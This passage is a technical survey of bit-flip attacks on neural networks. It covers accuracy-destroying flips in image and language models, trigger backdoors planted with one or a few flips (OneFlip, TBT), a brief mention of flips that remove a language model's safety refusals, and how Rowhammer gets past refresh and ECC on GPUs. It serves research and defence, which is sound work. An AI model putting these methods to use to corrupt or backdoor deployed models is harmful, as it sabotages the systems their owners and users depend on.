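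An 8-bit weight is the step size times (−128b₇ + 64b₆ + … + b₀), where each b is a bit. The slope of the loss with respect to one bit is therefore the slope with respect to the weight, times the step size, times that bit's place value. Within a weight, the top bit always has the steepest slope. If a bit's slope is positive, the loss rises when the bit goes from 0 to 1, so a bit that is already 1 is not worth flipping. The reverse holds if the slope is negative.

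The search then goes in rounds:

1. Run a small batch of images through the network and calculate the slope for every bit.
2. In one layer, choose the bit with the steepest slope, flip it, record the loss and flip it back. Do the same in every other layer.
3. Compare the recorded losses and make the flip with the highest loss permanent.
4. Start again with the damaged network, and stop when its accuracy has fallen to chance.

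If a network had three layers and the trial flips gave losses of 1.9, 4.2 and 2.6, the search would keep the flip in the second layer and begin the next round from a loss of 4.2.

The search first ranks bits by slope, which takes little compute even for millions of bits at once. But a slope describes the effect of a small change, and flipping a top bit moves the weight by 128 steps. The search therefore tries the highest-ranked flips, running the network again for each one to measure its true effect on the batch. In ResNet-18, ranking reduces about 93 million candidates to roughly twenty trials per round. The search recalculates the slopes after each flip it keeps because the damaged network responds differently from the original.

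Flipping a median of 13 of ResNet-18's 93.5 million bits, over five trials, cut its ImageNet accuracy from 69.5% to about 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. The larger ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 took 11 flips each, and AlexNet took 17. On CIFAR-10, networks with 4-bit or 6-bit weights were not consistently harder to ruin than networks with 8-bit weights, and most took fewer than 20 flips.

Early layers made better targets in some networks. Twenty flips in the first layer of a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 reduced its accuracy to 10%, while twenty in the last layer left it at 85%. Rakin and colleagues suggest that later layers amplify an early error, but concede that this explanation may be too simple. In ResNets, which have connections that skip over layers, the search spread its flips fairly evenly across layers.

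This result is compatible with Hong and colleagues' finding of no vulnerable parameters in 8-bit LeNet-5. They tested single bit flips in a network with about 62,600 parameters, while the progressive search accumulated flips, choosing each to add to the earlier damage, mostly in much larger networks.

Both papers studied image classifiers, and later attacks overturned the expectations they supported about what an attacker needs. Hong and colleagues argued that sign flips could not do severe damage, because most weights lie between −1 and 1 and changing their sign moves them by at most 2. Rakin and colleagues assumed that an attacker needs sample images and a search.

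### Flipping signs without data

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* describes Deep Neural Lesion, an attack that flips the signs of the weights with the largest absolute values in a network's first ten layers.

A short calculation suggests why size is a reasonable guide. For a change c in one weight,

change in loss ≈ slope × c + ½ × curvature × c²

where the curvature is the rate at which the slope itself changes. In a trained network the average slope is close to zero, so the second term dominates. Flipping the sign of a weight w changes it by −2w, which raises the loss by about 2 × curvature × w². If the curvature is similar across a layer, the largest weight does the most damage. This relies on an approximation for small changes, so it motivates the method without proving that it will work.

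In convolutional networks the attack flips at most one weight per filter, because two flips in the same filter can undo each other. The filter (−1, 1) from the earlier example turns the pixels 5, 5, 9, 9 into 0, 4, 0, where the 4 marks the edge. Flipping the first sign gives (1, 1) and the results 10, 14, 18, in which the edge no longer stands out. Flipping both signs gives (1, −1) and the results 0, −4, 0, which show the edge again with its sign reversed. The same effect appeared in MobileNetV3-Large, an image classifier. Two sign flips reduced its accuracy by 81%. A third flip in an already damaged filter lowered the accuracy loss to 47%, while a third flip in an unaltered filter raised it to 94%.

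A weight's location can matter more than its size. In ShuffleNetV2, another image classifier, the largest weights are in late layers. Flipping the five largest in the whole network reduced accuracy by 0.39%, while flipping only the largest one in the first ten layers reduced it by 93.9%.

After ten flips, 43 of 48 ImageNet models lost more than 60% of their accuracy. A few lost much less, such as ConvNeXt-Base at 28%. The paper has conflicting figures for ResNet-50. The abstract lists a 99.8% loss from two flips, but the comparison with other attacks lists eight flips, or one if the attacker may run the network once on random noise. Among 11 models with ten flips each, sign flips did more damage than exponent flips in six, exponent flips did more in four, and one was practically a tie. This is weak support for the paper's claim that sign flips usually do more damage in image models.

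Sign flips matter mainly because they can damage models in small number formats. Every signed weight has a sign, however few bits it uses. A ResNet-18 with binary weights, which store only a sign, lost 90% of its accuracy after five flips.

### One or two flips in a language model

In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) attacked seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and found that one bad weight was often enough to ruin a model. It was reasonable to expect no effect from one weight among billions, since a language model like Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 8 billion parameters, is about 320 times the size of ResNet-50.

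Each changed weight must stay between the smallest and largest weights in its layer, which makes the attack less conspicuous and avoids crashes. For a 16-bit weight of 0.5 in a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1, flipping the top exponent bit would give 32,768, which is not allowed. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit gives 0.500488, which is allowed but trivial. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, the largest change allowed. The attack scores each weight by multiplying the size of its largest allowed change by the absolute slope of the loss with respect to that weight. It then tries the 100 flips with the highest scores.

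The program can avoid scoring most weights because no permitted change can exceed the full range of the layer. Once a weight's slope times that range falls below the hundredth-best score so far, the program can skip that weight and every weight in the layer with a smaller slope. For Qwen3-14B, this reduced the number of calculations from 14.8 billion to 15,569, and the whole attack took about 18 minutes on one graphics processor.

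The main test was MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on 57 subjects. The accuracies below are percentages. In the 16-bit column, the models used bfloat16 and every attack flipped one bit. In the last column, the attack could change only the 8-bit weights.

| Model | 16-bit, before and after | 8-bit weights only, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53, 0 | 48, 0 (one flip) |
| Qwen3-4B | 69, 0 | 71, 0 (one flip) |
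| Qwen2.5-7B | 71, 0 | 63, 0 (one flip) |
| Qwen3-8B | 70, 0 | 67, 5 (one flip) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68, 0 | 69, 0 (one flip) |
| Gemma3-12B | 72, 0 | 64, 4 (five flips) |
| Qwen3-14B | 77, 0 | 79, 8 (one flip) |

Guo and colleagues took the best of three runs and scored each model on only 100 examples, so the percentages are rough, but a fall from 77% to 0% is far too large to be sampling error. The attack also did not depend on one particular bit. In the 16-bit models, it found between 8 and 53 flips that could each push MMLU accuracy below chance.

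These scores are well below the 25% expected from guessing. Unlike a damaged image classifier, which always outputs a class, a damaged language model can produce text that contains no valid answer, and the MMLU test counted only exact matches. Bit flips chosen using MMLU also reduced two of the models to 0% on arithmetic word problems, but the same models still scored 32% and 41% on ARC-Easy, a science quiz. That quiz was probably scored by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, which forces the model to pick one.

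*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* reports similar damage from sign flips. The most striking case is Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, many layers contain a large set of small networks called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. Flipping two signs, in two different experts, cut the model's accuracy on 50 mathematics problems from 78% to 0% and made it repeat the same sentence over and over. Qwen3-4B and Nemotron Nano 8B took more flips to disable. With the version of the attack that runs the model once on random input, 4 flips removed 95% of Qwen3-4B's accuracy, and 17 reduced Nemotron Nano's to zero.

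A broken expert can ruin a model's answers even when it processes few of the tokens. In a related test, flipping the top exponent bit of one weight in an expert reduced accuracy to 0%, although the router sent only 4% of the tokens to that expert. The model used the expert while processing the question and produced gibberish from the first word of its answer. This is probably because later tokens depend on the model's internal record of earlier ones, so an error made while processing the question affects the whole answer.

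Guo and colleagues' gradient scores and the simple ranking by size identified similar parts of the network. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many of the bits whose flips ruined the model were in the second block's down-projection, the matrix that feeds a block's intermediate results back into the main stream of numbers. The two flips in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking were also in early down-projections. Protecting that one matrix in Llama would not have been enough, because when Guo and colleagues excluded it, they still found 18 single flips that ruined the model, most of them in the first block.

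Even in models this large, the damage depends on which bits the attacker flips. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which Almalky's group flipped 500 sign bits in Qwen-1.8B. The model still judged whether film reviews were positive with 94% accuracy.

Newer attacks are often designed to keep the model working. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) flips bits in the routers of mixture-of-experts models to make answers longer, which raises the bill for customers who pay by the token. Lin, Zheng and colleagues found that a few experts are much more active when a model is about to end its answer. For each of these experts, the attack tests which bit flips in the router's weights would most reduce how often the router chooses that expert. The test reuses stored intermediate values instead of running the whole model again, and takes about 16 seconds per expert.

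The headline average increase of 5,912% in output length comes from manually switching off an average of fewer than four experts. Lin and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what bit flips can achieve. The percentage is so large partly because the original answers were short. Lin and colleagues cut off generation at 1,024 tokens, so an answer that grew by 5,912% and hit that limit must have started at about 17 tokens.

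Other attacks change which requests a model refuses, or make its answers wrong. *TFL* (2026), which presents its own targeted attack, describes two earlier ones. PrisonBreak bypassed language models' safety training with fewer than 25 bit flips, and SilentStriker makes answers wrong while keeping the text fluent.

### Why are random flips usually harmless?

Most bits have low place values. In an 8-bit weight, flipping any one of the five lowest bits moves the weight by at most 16 steps, out of a range of 255. Even a large error in one weight is often small compared with the sum it enters, which may contain hundreds of other products. Random errors also push the outputs in different directions and partly cancel, while each flip in a progressive search adds to the loss from earlier flips.

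Networks can withstand many random sign flips. Nemotron Nano's score on the mathematics problems fell only from 94% to 92% after 100 random sign flips in its first five blocks. Many of the 48 image models stayed accurate after as many as 100,000 flips, but at least 16 lost half their accuracy or more at that number.

The damage from random flips also depends on the number format. Hong and colleagues estimated that one flip at a random position in a 32-bit VGG16 has at least a 1.3% chance of doing serious damage, because about 42% of the parameters are vulnerable to a flip in the top exponent bit, which is one of 32 bits. If the flips are independent, 100 of them have about a 73% chance of including at least one damaging flip. The 100 random flips that barely affected Rakin and colleagues' ResNet-18 were all in 8-bit weights. In a language model, a single random flip can do serious damage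 if it lands on a top exponent bit. One such flip left Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking with 6% accuracy.

Quantized models therefore have a weak spot in the few parameters that stay at high precision. Abumandour and colleagues flipped random bits in six convolutional networks and measured the squared change in the logits. For a typical group of 32-bit biases, the expected change was 65 to 12,000 times as large as for a typical group of 8-bit weights. The 8-bit weights make up between 90.3% and 99.8% of the networks' parameter bits, so a random flip usually hits one of them. Quantized networks can thus look robust in random tests and still contain parameters in which almost any flip is dangerous.

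It also fits the result for 8-bit LeNet-5, in which Hong and colleagues had quantized the parameters in every layer, apparently leaving no wide biases to corrupt. But not all high-precision values are fragile. The same researchers found that corrupting the stored averages and variances in InceptionV3's normalization layers did negligible damage.

In the language models that Guo and colleagues tested, the high-precision parameters made the attack easier but were not essential. An attacker with access to all parameters of the quantized models could push accuracy below chance with one flip in all 14 combinations of model and test. One flip was still enough in 11 of the 14 when the attacker had access only to the 8-bit weights.

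Abumandour and colleagues built their attack, CoarseHammer, around these parameters. It selects small high-precision groups by their size and format and can use a flip in any of their bits, so it needs only the architecture. But it takes more flips. When faults landed in the chosen groups, successful runs took a median of up to 24 flips, depending on the model, while Guo and colleagues usually needed to flip one exact bit. If the owner keeps training the model, an attacker who relies on one exact bit may have to search again, but CoarseHammer's targets stay the same because training changes the parameters' values and not their formats.

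## Can a fault be made to affect only chosen inputs?

The owner of a ruined network will soon notice and can end the attack by reloading the parameters. An attacker who wants the change to last, or who wants one particular wrong answer, has to leave the network's other answers unchanged. To counter the global effect, the attacker needs a change δ for which the term g(x) · δ in the gradient formula is large for the chosen inputs and close to zero for all others.

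In the one-parameter classifier, an attacker cannot change the output for the input 1 alone. Moving it from P to N requires setting b below −1, which also moves every input between 0 and 1. In a large network, the attacker can combine changes to many parameters, so there may be changes whose effects cancel out on most inputs, or parameters that matter only for a few.

### One bias, or a compressed gradient step

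The single bias attack, which Liu and colleagues published in 2017, isn't designed to limit the fault's effect to chosen inputs. In its simplest form, as Khalid and colleagues describe it, the attacker raises the last-layer bias of the target class. This bias is added directly to the class's logit, so raising it by 2.1 raises the logit by 2.1 for every input.

Suppose a network classifies a photograph as "cat", with a logit of 9 for "cat" and 7 for "ship". Adding 2.1 to the ship bias changes the classification to "ship", but it does the same to every other photograph whose ship logit is less than 2.1 below the highest. The attacker can reduce this side effect only by choosing an image whose ship logit is already close to the highest, or by targeting whichever class came second.

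The attacker can also change a bias in a hidden layer (any layer before the last). According to *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021), this works only in networks that use ReLU and requires a severe change to the bias. This is probably because ReLU has no upper limit. Older activation functions such as the sigmoid never output more than 1, so even an enormous bias can't make one unit outweigh the rest.

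Liu's group designed a second method, the gradient descent attack, for attackers who need to be stealthier. *SNIFF* (2020) compares it to the fast gradient sign method, applied to the parameters instead of the input. The attacker searches one layer at a time, following the gradient until the network mislabels the chosen image. This changes many parameters by small amounts, so the attacker then undoes the smallest change, checks that the image is still misclassified, and repeats. This compression step indirectly limits side effects by leaving more of the network unchanged.

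Zhao and colleagues report that, in the best case, the methods of Liu's group lowered accuracy by 3.86 percentage points on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and by 2.35 points on CIFAR-10. Each test set has 10,000 images, so changing one answer on purpose produced about 390 extra errors on MNIST and 240 on CIFAR-10.

### The fault sneaking attack

Zhao and colleagues made the other images part of the problem. Their attacker collects R images with known correct labels and picks S of them to misclassify, each with its own target label. The other R − S images must keep their correct labels. The attacker then looks for the parameter change δ that minimises the sum of three parts:

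D(δ) + Σ (shortfalls of the S chosen images) + Σ (shortfalls of the R − S other images)

D(δ) measures the change itself, either by the number of parameters it alters or by its overall size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The shortfall of an image is

c · max(highest logit among the other classes − logit of the wanted class, 0)

The wanted class is the target label for the S chosen images and the correct label for the others. The constant c sets how much each image counts. If a cat photograph has logits of 9 for "cat" and 7 for "ship", its shortfall is 2c if the attacker wants "ship" and zero if the attacker wants "cat". A shortfall never goes below zero, so once an image is in its wanted class, the attacker gains nothing by increasing the logit margin.

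The number of altered parameters is hard to minimise because changing a parameter by 0.001 adds as much to the count as changing it by 5, so the count has no useful slope to follow. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the alternating direction method of multipliers, an older optimisation technique that splits a hard problem into easier ones. The program keeps two copies of the list of changes. It makes the first copy sparse without using the images, then adjusts the second to reduce the shortfalls without counting parameters. A penalty on the difference between the copies pulls them together, and a running tally of past differences strengthens the pull from round to round. The technique usually converges within a few tens of rounds.

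In the sparse step, the program keeps every change whose square exceeds 2/ρ, where ρ is the weight of the penalty, and sets the others to zero. With ρ = 2 the cutoff is 1, so the changes 0.3, −1.5, 0.8 and 2 become 0, −1.5, 0 and 2. The next step may restore some of the deleted changes if they are needed to get the images classified as the attack requires.

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on two small networks with the same architecture, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. To make the network misclassify a single digit, without having to preserve its classification of any other image, they had to alter 14,016 parameters in the first fully connected layer, 5,390 in the second or 222 in the last, so they restricted the later experiments to the last layer.

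They also tried changing only that layer's ten biases. Changing two biases was enough for one image and changing four was enough for two, but the attack always failed with four or eight images. To see why, suppose one image must be reclassified from 3 to 5 and another from 5 to 3. The first change requires raising the bias for 5 relative to the bias for 3, and the second requires the opposite. No set of biases can do both, because the same biases apply to both images, but changing the weights can, because each weight multiplies a number that differs between the two images.

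### How many other answers change?

The R − S protected images are only a sample of the inputs the network will receive, so Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on the full test sets after the attack. The unmodified networks scored 99.5% on MNIST and 79.5% on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy in per cent after attacks on one image and on 16 images.

| R | MNIST, S = 1 | MNIST, S = 16 | CIFAR-10, S = 1 | CIFAR-10, S = 16 |
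|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85.2 | 29.7 | 57.7 | 18.3 |
| 100 | 96.9 | 65.2 | 67.5 | 31.5 |
| 200 | 96.7 | 92.6 | 72.3 | 35.4 |
| 500 | 98.6 | 95.9 | 78.5 | 73.2 |
| 1,000 | 98.7 | 96.9 | 78.5 | 76.4 |

When the attacker targets S = 16 images out of R = 50 and protects the other 34, the attack ruins the network's accuracy on nearly all other images. With 984 protected images, changing the same 16 targets lowers accuracy by only 2.6 points on MNIST and 3.1 on CIFAR-10. The protected images work much like training data. A few dozen barely constrain the last layer's 2,010 parameters, so the network's outputs on other images can change almost arbitrarily, while about a thousand constrain the parameters fairly well.

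Even in the best results, the fault affects many more images than the attacker chose. Attacking one image with R = 1,000 lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-10, or about 80 and 100 extra errors in 10,000 images. An owner who watches only overall accuracy might overlook this loss, especially on CIFAR-10, where the intact network already misclassified a fifth of the images.

The attack was also limited in how many images it could affect at once. It almost always succeeded with fewer than ten chosen images. With more, the success rate fell, and the number of images that changed label usually stayed around ten. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the network's tolerance for hidden faults. The limit may arise partly because the attack changes only the last layer and can't alter the 200 numbers that reach it. If those numbers are nearly the same for two images, the last layer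 will treat them almost alike whatever its weights are. Zhao and colleagues did not measure the limit with earlier layers included, and these were small networks by the standards of 2019, so ten isn't a general limit.

Hiding a misclassification also required changing many parameters. To alter five digits and protect 15 others, the version of the attack that minimises the number of changes modified 1,606 of the 2,010 parameters. The version that minimises their overall size modified 1,964, but the total size of the changes was less than half as large. With up to four chosen digits, the number of modified parameters tended to fall as R rose from 200 to 1,000 and more images were protected, probably because preserving so many answers requires keeping the network close to the original. The attack still assumes that someone can set hundreds of stored numbers to exact values.

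### Adding a trigger

The fault sneaking attack relies on a difference between the chosen images and all the others, and sometimes that difference is small. An attacker who also controls the inputs can create the difference by adding a trigger. The altered parameters and the trigger together form a backdoor, which attackers usually create by poisoning.

Changing one weight barely affects the network's output for an image if that weight's input is close to zero. The attacker can therefore pick a weight whose input is small for ordinary images and design a trigger that makes it large. Adding the trigger to an image then activates a unit like the inactive one in the toy classifier.

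Rakin, He and Fan (2019), who also developed the progressive bit search, built the first backdoor of this kind for networks already in use, the Targeted Bit Trojan (*TBT*). The attacker knows the weights of an 8-bit network and has a small batch of test images, but no training data. The attacker first uses gradients to find the units that most influence the target class through the last layer. The attacker then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the pixels of the trigger, a small square patch, until each of those units outputs a value near 10.

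The attacker then uses gradient descent on a copy of the network to adjust the weights that connect these units to the target class. The aim is for ordinary images to keep their correct labels and for images with the patch to be classified as the target class. The attacker then compares the adjusted weights with the originals, bit by bit, to find which bits to flip.

The best-known result is for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where 84 flips out of about 88 million weight bits sent 92% of test images with the patch to the target class. The same flips reduced clean accuracy from 91.9% to 82.3%, which an owner could well notice. More flips hid the backdoor better:

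| Bits flipped | Weights changed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 10 | 79.5% | 79.7% |
| 84 | 24 | 82.3% | 91.9% |
| 413 | 97 | 89.1% | 93.2% |
| 803 | 188 | 89.2% | 95.6% |

The patch in these tests covered 9.76% of the image. With an 11.82% patch and 627 flips, clean accuracy rose to 90.6% and the success rate to 96.0%. Both were lower with a 6.25% patch and about the same number of flips. The attacker can therefore trade flips for a more visible trigger.

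The position of the patch also mattered. One class was a poor target when the patch was in the bottom right corner, with 80.8% attack success and 80.9% clean accuracy. Moving the patch to the top left raised these figures to 96.4% and 87.9%. Rakin and colleagues suspect that the features defining a class tend to lie in particular parts of the image.

The Targeted Bit Trojan paper also compares its bit-flip attack with BadNets, which plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data. For a VGG-16 trained on photographs of house numbers, the poisoned network classified 98.95% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.56% for the intact network, and the trigger almost never failed. Targeted Bit Trojan reduced clean accuracy to 73.9%, and its trigger worked 73.8% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the success rates were closer, at 99.8% for poisoning and 93.2% for bit flips. Poisoning has an advantage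 because training can adjust all 11 million weights both to classify clean images correctly and to respond to the trigger, whereas the bit-flip attacker changed 150.

### OneFlip

Later attacks needed fewer bit flips. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, USENIX Security Symposium, 2025) introduced OneFlip, which plants a backdoor in a network with 32-bit weights by flipping a single bit. Averaged over four networks, 99.6% of images with the trigger were classified as the target class, and accuracy on clean images fell by 0.06 percentage points.

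Flipping a weight's top exponent bit would make that weight influential but ruin the network, so Li and colleagues looked for a safer range of values. They overwrote the last-layer weights of a ResNet-18 one at a time. Many of the weights could be set anywhere from 1 to 30 with little effect on clean accuracy, but noticeably fewer could be set to 40.

No single bit flip moves an ordinary weight into the middle of that range. Trained weights mostly lie between −1 and 1, and flipping any exponent bit other than the top one leaves them below 2 in magnitude. The attack therefore makes only a modest change to the weight and relies on a strong trigger.

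1. The attacker searches the last layer for positive weights whose top exponent bit is 0 and whose other seven exponent bits include exactly one 0. Turning that 0 into a 1 always gives a value of at least 1 and less than 2. For instance, 0.75 becomes 1.5 and 0.3 becomes 1.2.
2. The attacker tries each such flip on a copy of the network with 1,024 clean images, and discards any flip that lowers accuracy by more than 0.1%.
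3. Each remaining weight connects a unit in the layer before to one class. With the network frozen, the attacker uses gradient descent to compute a trigger that makes this unit's output far larger than those of its neighbours.
4. The attacker tests each weight together with its trigger and keeps only the pairs that send every sample image to the target class.
5. Once a fault has flipped the chosen bit in the victim's memory, any input with the trigger should produce the target class.

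The trigger consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m, which blend with an image x as

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The mask sets how much of the trigger pattern replaces the image at each pixel, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The attacker penalises the sum of the mask's entries to keep the trigger faint, but this makes it harder for the trigger to activate the target neuron. In Targeted Bit Trojan, the attacker computes the trigger before choosing which bits to flip, whereas in OneFlip the attacker chooses the flip first and must then use a trigger that suits that weight.

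Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with a weight that goes from 0.75 to 1.5 and a unit whose output goes from 0.1 on an ordinary image to 10 with the trigger. Suppose, to extend their example, that the rest of the network puts "dog" 12 points ahead of the target class, and that the same unit feeds "dog" through a weight of 0.1. The lead of "dog" over the target class is then:

| | Weight 0.75 | Weight 1.5 |
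|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image (unit outputs 0.1) | 12 + 0.01 − 0.075 = 11.935 | 12 + 0.01 − 0.15 = 11.86 |
| Image with trigger (unit outputs 10) | 12 + 1 − 7.5 = 5.5 | 12 + 1 − 15 = −2 |

The flip alone changes almost nothing, and the trigger alone leaves "dog" well ahead. Together they make the target class win. (The trigger alone still takes away more than half of the lead, so an image with a narrower lead could change class without any fault.)

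The results were similar on small photographs, traffic signs and the much larger ImageNet pictures. Each figure is an average over five trials and all target classes.

| Data and network | Accuracy before | Loss of clean accuracy, percentage points | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% |
| German traffic signs, VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% |
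| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% |

On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a loss of 0.01 points is one extra error. The fault sneaking attack caused about a hundred extra errors on the same test set to change a single answer, though in a different network. The trigger accounts for most of the difference, because it drives the unit to a level that ordinary images hardly ever reach. But OneFlip needs that trigger in the input, so an attacker who can't alter the input still needs something like the fault sneaking attack, which causes more errors on other images.

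Li and colleagues also adapted Targeted Bit Trojan to 32-bit weights and found that it needed more than 2,000 flips on every network. The comparison somewhat favors OneFlip, because Rakin's group designed Targeted Bit Trojan for 8-bit integers, where it needs far fewer flips. The exponent-bit technique doesn't carry over to integers, but a separate method, SoleFlip, plants a backdoor in quantized image classifiers with one flip (Li et al., 2025, *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*). Its average success rate was 98.9%, with no average loss of clean accuracy.

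The chosen inputs can also be a whole category of requests, since researchers have reported bit flips that remove a language model's trained refusals.

### Why can a change stay silent on almost everything?

OneFlip works because networks contain weights they barely use for ordinary images. *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to expect that a change to a model can affect its response to one trigger and almost nothing else. The attacker in the paper can edit the model freely, as a disgruntled member of the development team might. The owner keeps a secret validation set of up to M inputs and regularly checks that the model's outputs on them haven't changed. The attacker wants the model to pass this check and still give a chosen output for one trigger input.

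The attacker adds or rewrites a single unit:

D · max(0, w · Φ(u) − b)

Here Φ(u) is the list of n numbers that the earlier layers produce for an input u, and D sets the strength of the unit's output. The lists for the validation inputs all lie within a distance R of zero (in the fault sneaking attack, R was the number of images). The attacker needs to know only R and a rough limit on M. The attacker picks a random direction in the space of these lists, then searches for a trigger, an input whose list lies in that direction at a distance of δR from zero, where δ is now a fraction between 0 and 1. The weights w point towards the trigger's list, and the bias b keeps the unit inactive unless an input's list reaches nearly as far in the same direction (95% of the way in the experiments).

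The argument relies on the fact that two randomly chosen directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular, and in n dimensions its typical size is about 1/√n, or roughly 0.07 for n = 200. If the trigger lies a third of the way from the centre to the edge, a validation input at the edge needs a cosine of about 0.3 to activate the unit, more than four times the typical size. Inputs nearer the centre need an even higher cosine.

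If the attacker can hit the random direction exactly, the chance that any of the M validation inputs activates the unit is at most

M · K · (1 − q²)^((n − 1)/2) / q

where q is δ times a safety factor, 0.9 in the experiments, and K is a number that shrinks slowly as n grows. The power is what matters. With q = 0.3 and M = 2,500, the formula guarantees nothing for n = 100. It limits the chance of failure to about 2% for n = 200 and about 0.014% for n = 300. The randomness comes entirely from the attacker's choice of direction, so the owner can't escape the bound by choosing a cleverer validation set of the same size, as long as its lists stay within R.

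The guarantee weakens quickly as the trigger becomes less accurate. With n = 200, if the trigger misses the intended point by 1% of its distance from the centre, the attack succeeds with a probability of at least 95.6%. This minimum falls to 10.5% for a 5% miss, and there is no guarantee for a 10% miss. Tyukin and colleagues obtain a guarantee of 88.6% for a 10% miss by also assuming that the validation inputs don't bunch together in the space of lists.

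Their experiments counted an attempt as successful only if the new unit output exactly zero for every validation image. On MNIST, with lists of 200 numbers, all 20 attempts succeeded when the team added a unit, and 17 of 20 when they replaced an existing one. Most triggers did not fool the intact networks, which gave 14 of the 20 the same label as the ordinary pictures used to make them.

Dimension also mattered in practice. When the team compressed the MNIST lists to fewer numbers, successes fell to 10 and 8 out of 20. Successes recovered only when the team moved the trigger twice as far out. On CIFAR-10, 13 of 20 added units stayed silent. The lists there had 128 numbers, but on average fewer than nine were nonzero, so the images occupied far fewer than 128 dimensions.

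Replacing a unit works only if the network can do without the old one. The team could remove any one of 85 units from the 128-unit attacked layer of the CIFAR-10 network without changing any answers on the validation set. Wider layers had more spare units. Removing the unit with the weakest outgoing weights had no effect in over 90% of MNIST networks with 400 units in the attacked layer, compared with a little over 60% of those with ten.

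Memory faults are a poor tool for building a unit like this. In the MNIST experiments, replacing one unit meant setting 200 incoming weights, a bias and ten outgoing weights to particular values, which in 32-bit numbers would probably take thousands of exact bit flips. The theoretical guarantee that the unit will stay inactive also covers only a finite set of checks, and other inputs that resemble the trigger closely enough will activate it too. OneFlip gives up this guarantee and looks for an existing unit whose activation on ordinary inputs is already low enough, so the attacker needs to flip only one bit.

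## How are stored parameters changed from outside?

OneFlip needs only one bit to change, but the attacker has no permission to write to the memory that holds it. Processors and graphics cards give each program its own part of memory and block its writes to the rest. Fault injection gets around this check without writing to the victim's memory. It disturbs the charge or current that represents the bit, so the hardware later reads a different value. Rowhammer does this from software, using ordinary reads of the attacker's own memory. Lasers, electromagnetic pulses and disturbed power supplies do it from outside the chip and usually require physical access to the device.

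### How reading one row disturbs another

While a model runs, its parameters are normally in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), either the computer's main memory or the memory on a graphics card (GPU). A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge. A charge means 1 in some cells and 0 in others. The cells form rows of one or two kilobytes, so a row can hold up to about a thousand 16-bit weights. Thousands of rows form a bank. To read any number in a row, the memory must activate the whole row, which copies its contents into a buffer that the bank's rows share.

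The charge leaks away over time, so the memory controller regularly refreshes each row, restoring its cells to full charge. In GDDR6, the graphics memory used in most of the experiments below, every row is refreshed at least once every 32 milliseconds. Activating a row makes cells in nearby rows leak faster, and thousands of activations between two refreshes can drain a weak cell enough that it reads as the opposite value. Yoongu Kim and colleagues described this effect, now called Rowhammer, in 2014.

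Because the disturbance drains charge, a flippable cell normally flips in only one direction, from 1 to 0 if charge represents 1 and from 0 to 1 if charge represents 0. An attacker who wants to enlarge a floating-point weight needs a cell that flips from 0 to 1, because the top exponent bit of a trained weight is nearly always 0.

Newer types of memory need fewer activations to flip a bit than DDR3, an older type of main memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites minimums of 139,000 for DDR3, 10,000 for its successor DDR4, and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type. It reports a measured minimum of 12,300 on a GDDR6 graphics card. A bank can activate a row about every 45 nanoseconds, so 12,300 activations take just over half a millisecond.

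Memory makers responded with target row refresh, in which the memory chip tracks rows with unusually many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. But the chip can track only a limited number of rows at once, apparently 16 per bank on the card in the GPUHammer experiments, and attackers get past the protection by repeatedly activating more rows than it can track. This leaves fewer activations for the rows next to the target. In GPUHammer, each repeatedly activated row received about 16,000 activations between refreshes, close to the minimum of 12,300 needed to flip a bit, so only the weakest cells flipped.

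### What does ECC do with three flips?

The second protection, ECC, stores extra check bits with the data. The usual kind corrects one flip and detects two. The smallest code with this property stores a single bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. Suppose the memory should hold 0000:

| Number of flips | Memory now holds | Nearest valid pattern | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
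| 1 | 1000 | 0000 | Restores the right value |
| 2 | 1100 | 0000 and 1111 are equally near | Reports an error it can't correct |
| 3 | 1110 | 1111 | "Corrects" the data to the wrong value |

If three of the four copies of a bit flip, the code changes the one copy that was still right and records a successful repair. Real codes use far fewer extra bits than this, but their valid patterns also differ in at least four places, so three flips can leave the stored data one flip away from a wrong valid pattern.

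NVIDIA doesn't publish the error-correcting code used in its graphics cards. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred from their experiments that one byte of check bits protects 16 bytes of data, the size of eight 16-bit weights. Two flips in one of these groups caused an error the card could detect but not correct, which stopped every program on the card and forced a reset. When three flips fell within a group, the card flipped a fourth bit and counted the error as corrected.

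On workstation cards with GDDR6, ECC is optional and usually off. Turning it on takes up about 6% of the memory. In the GPUHammer measurements, it also slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

### DeepHammer and GPUHammer

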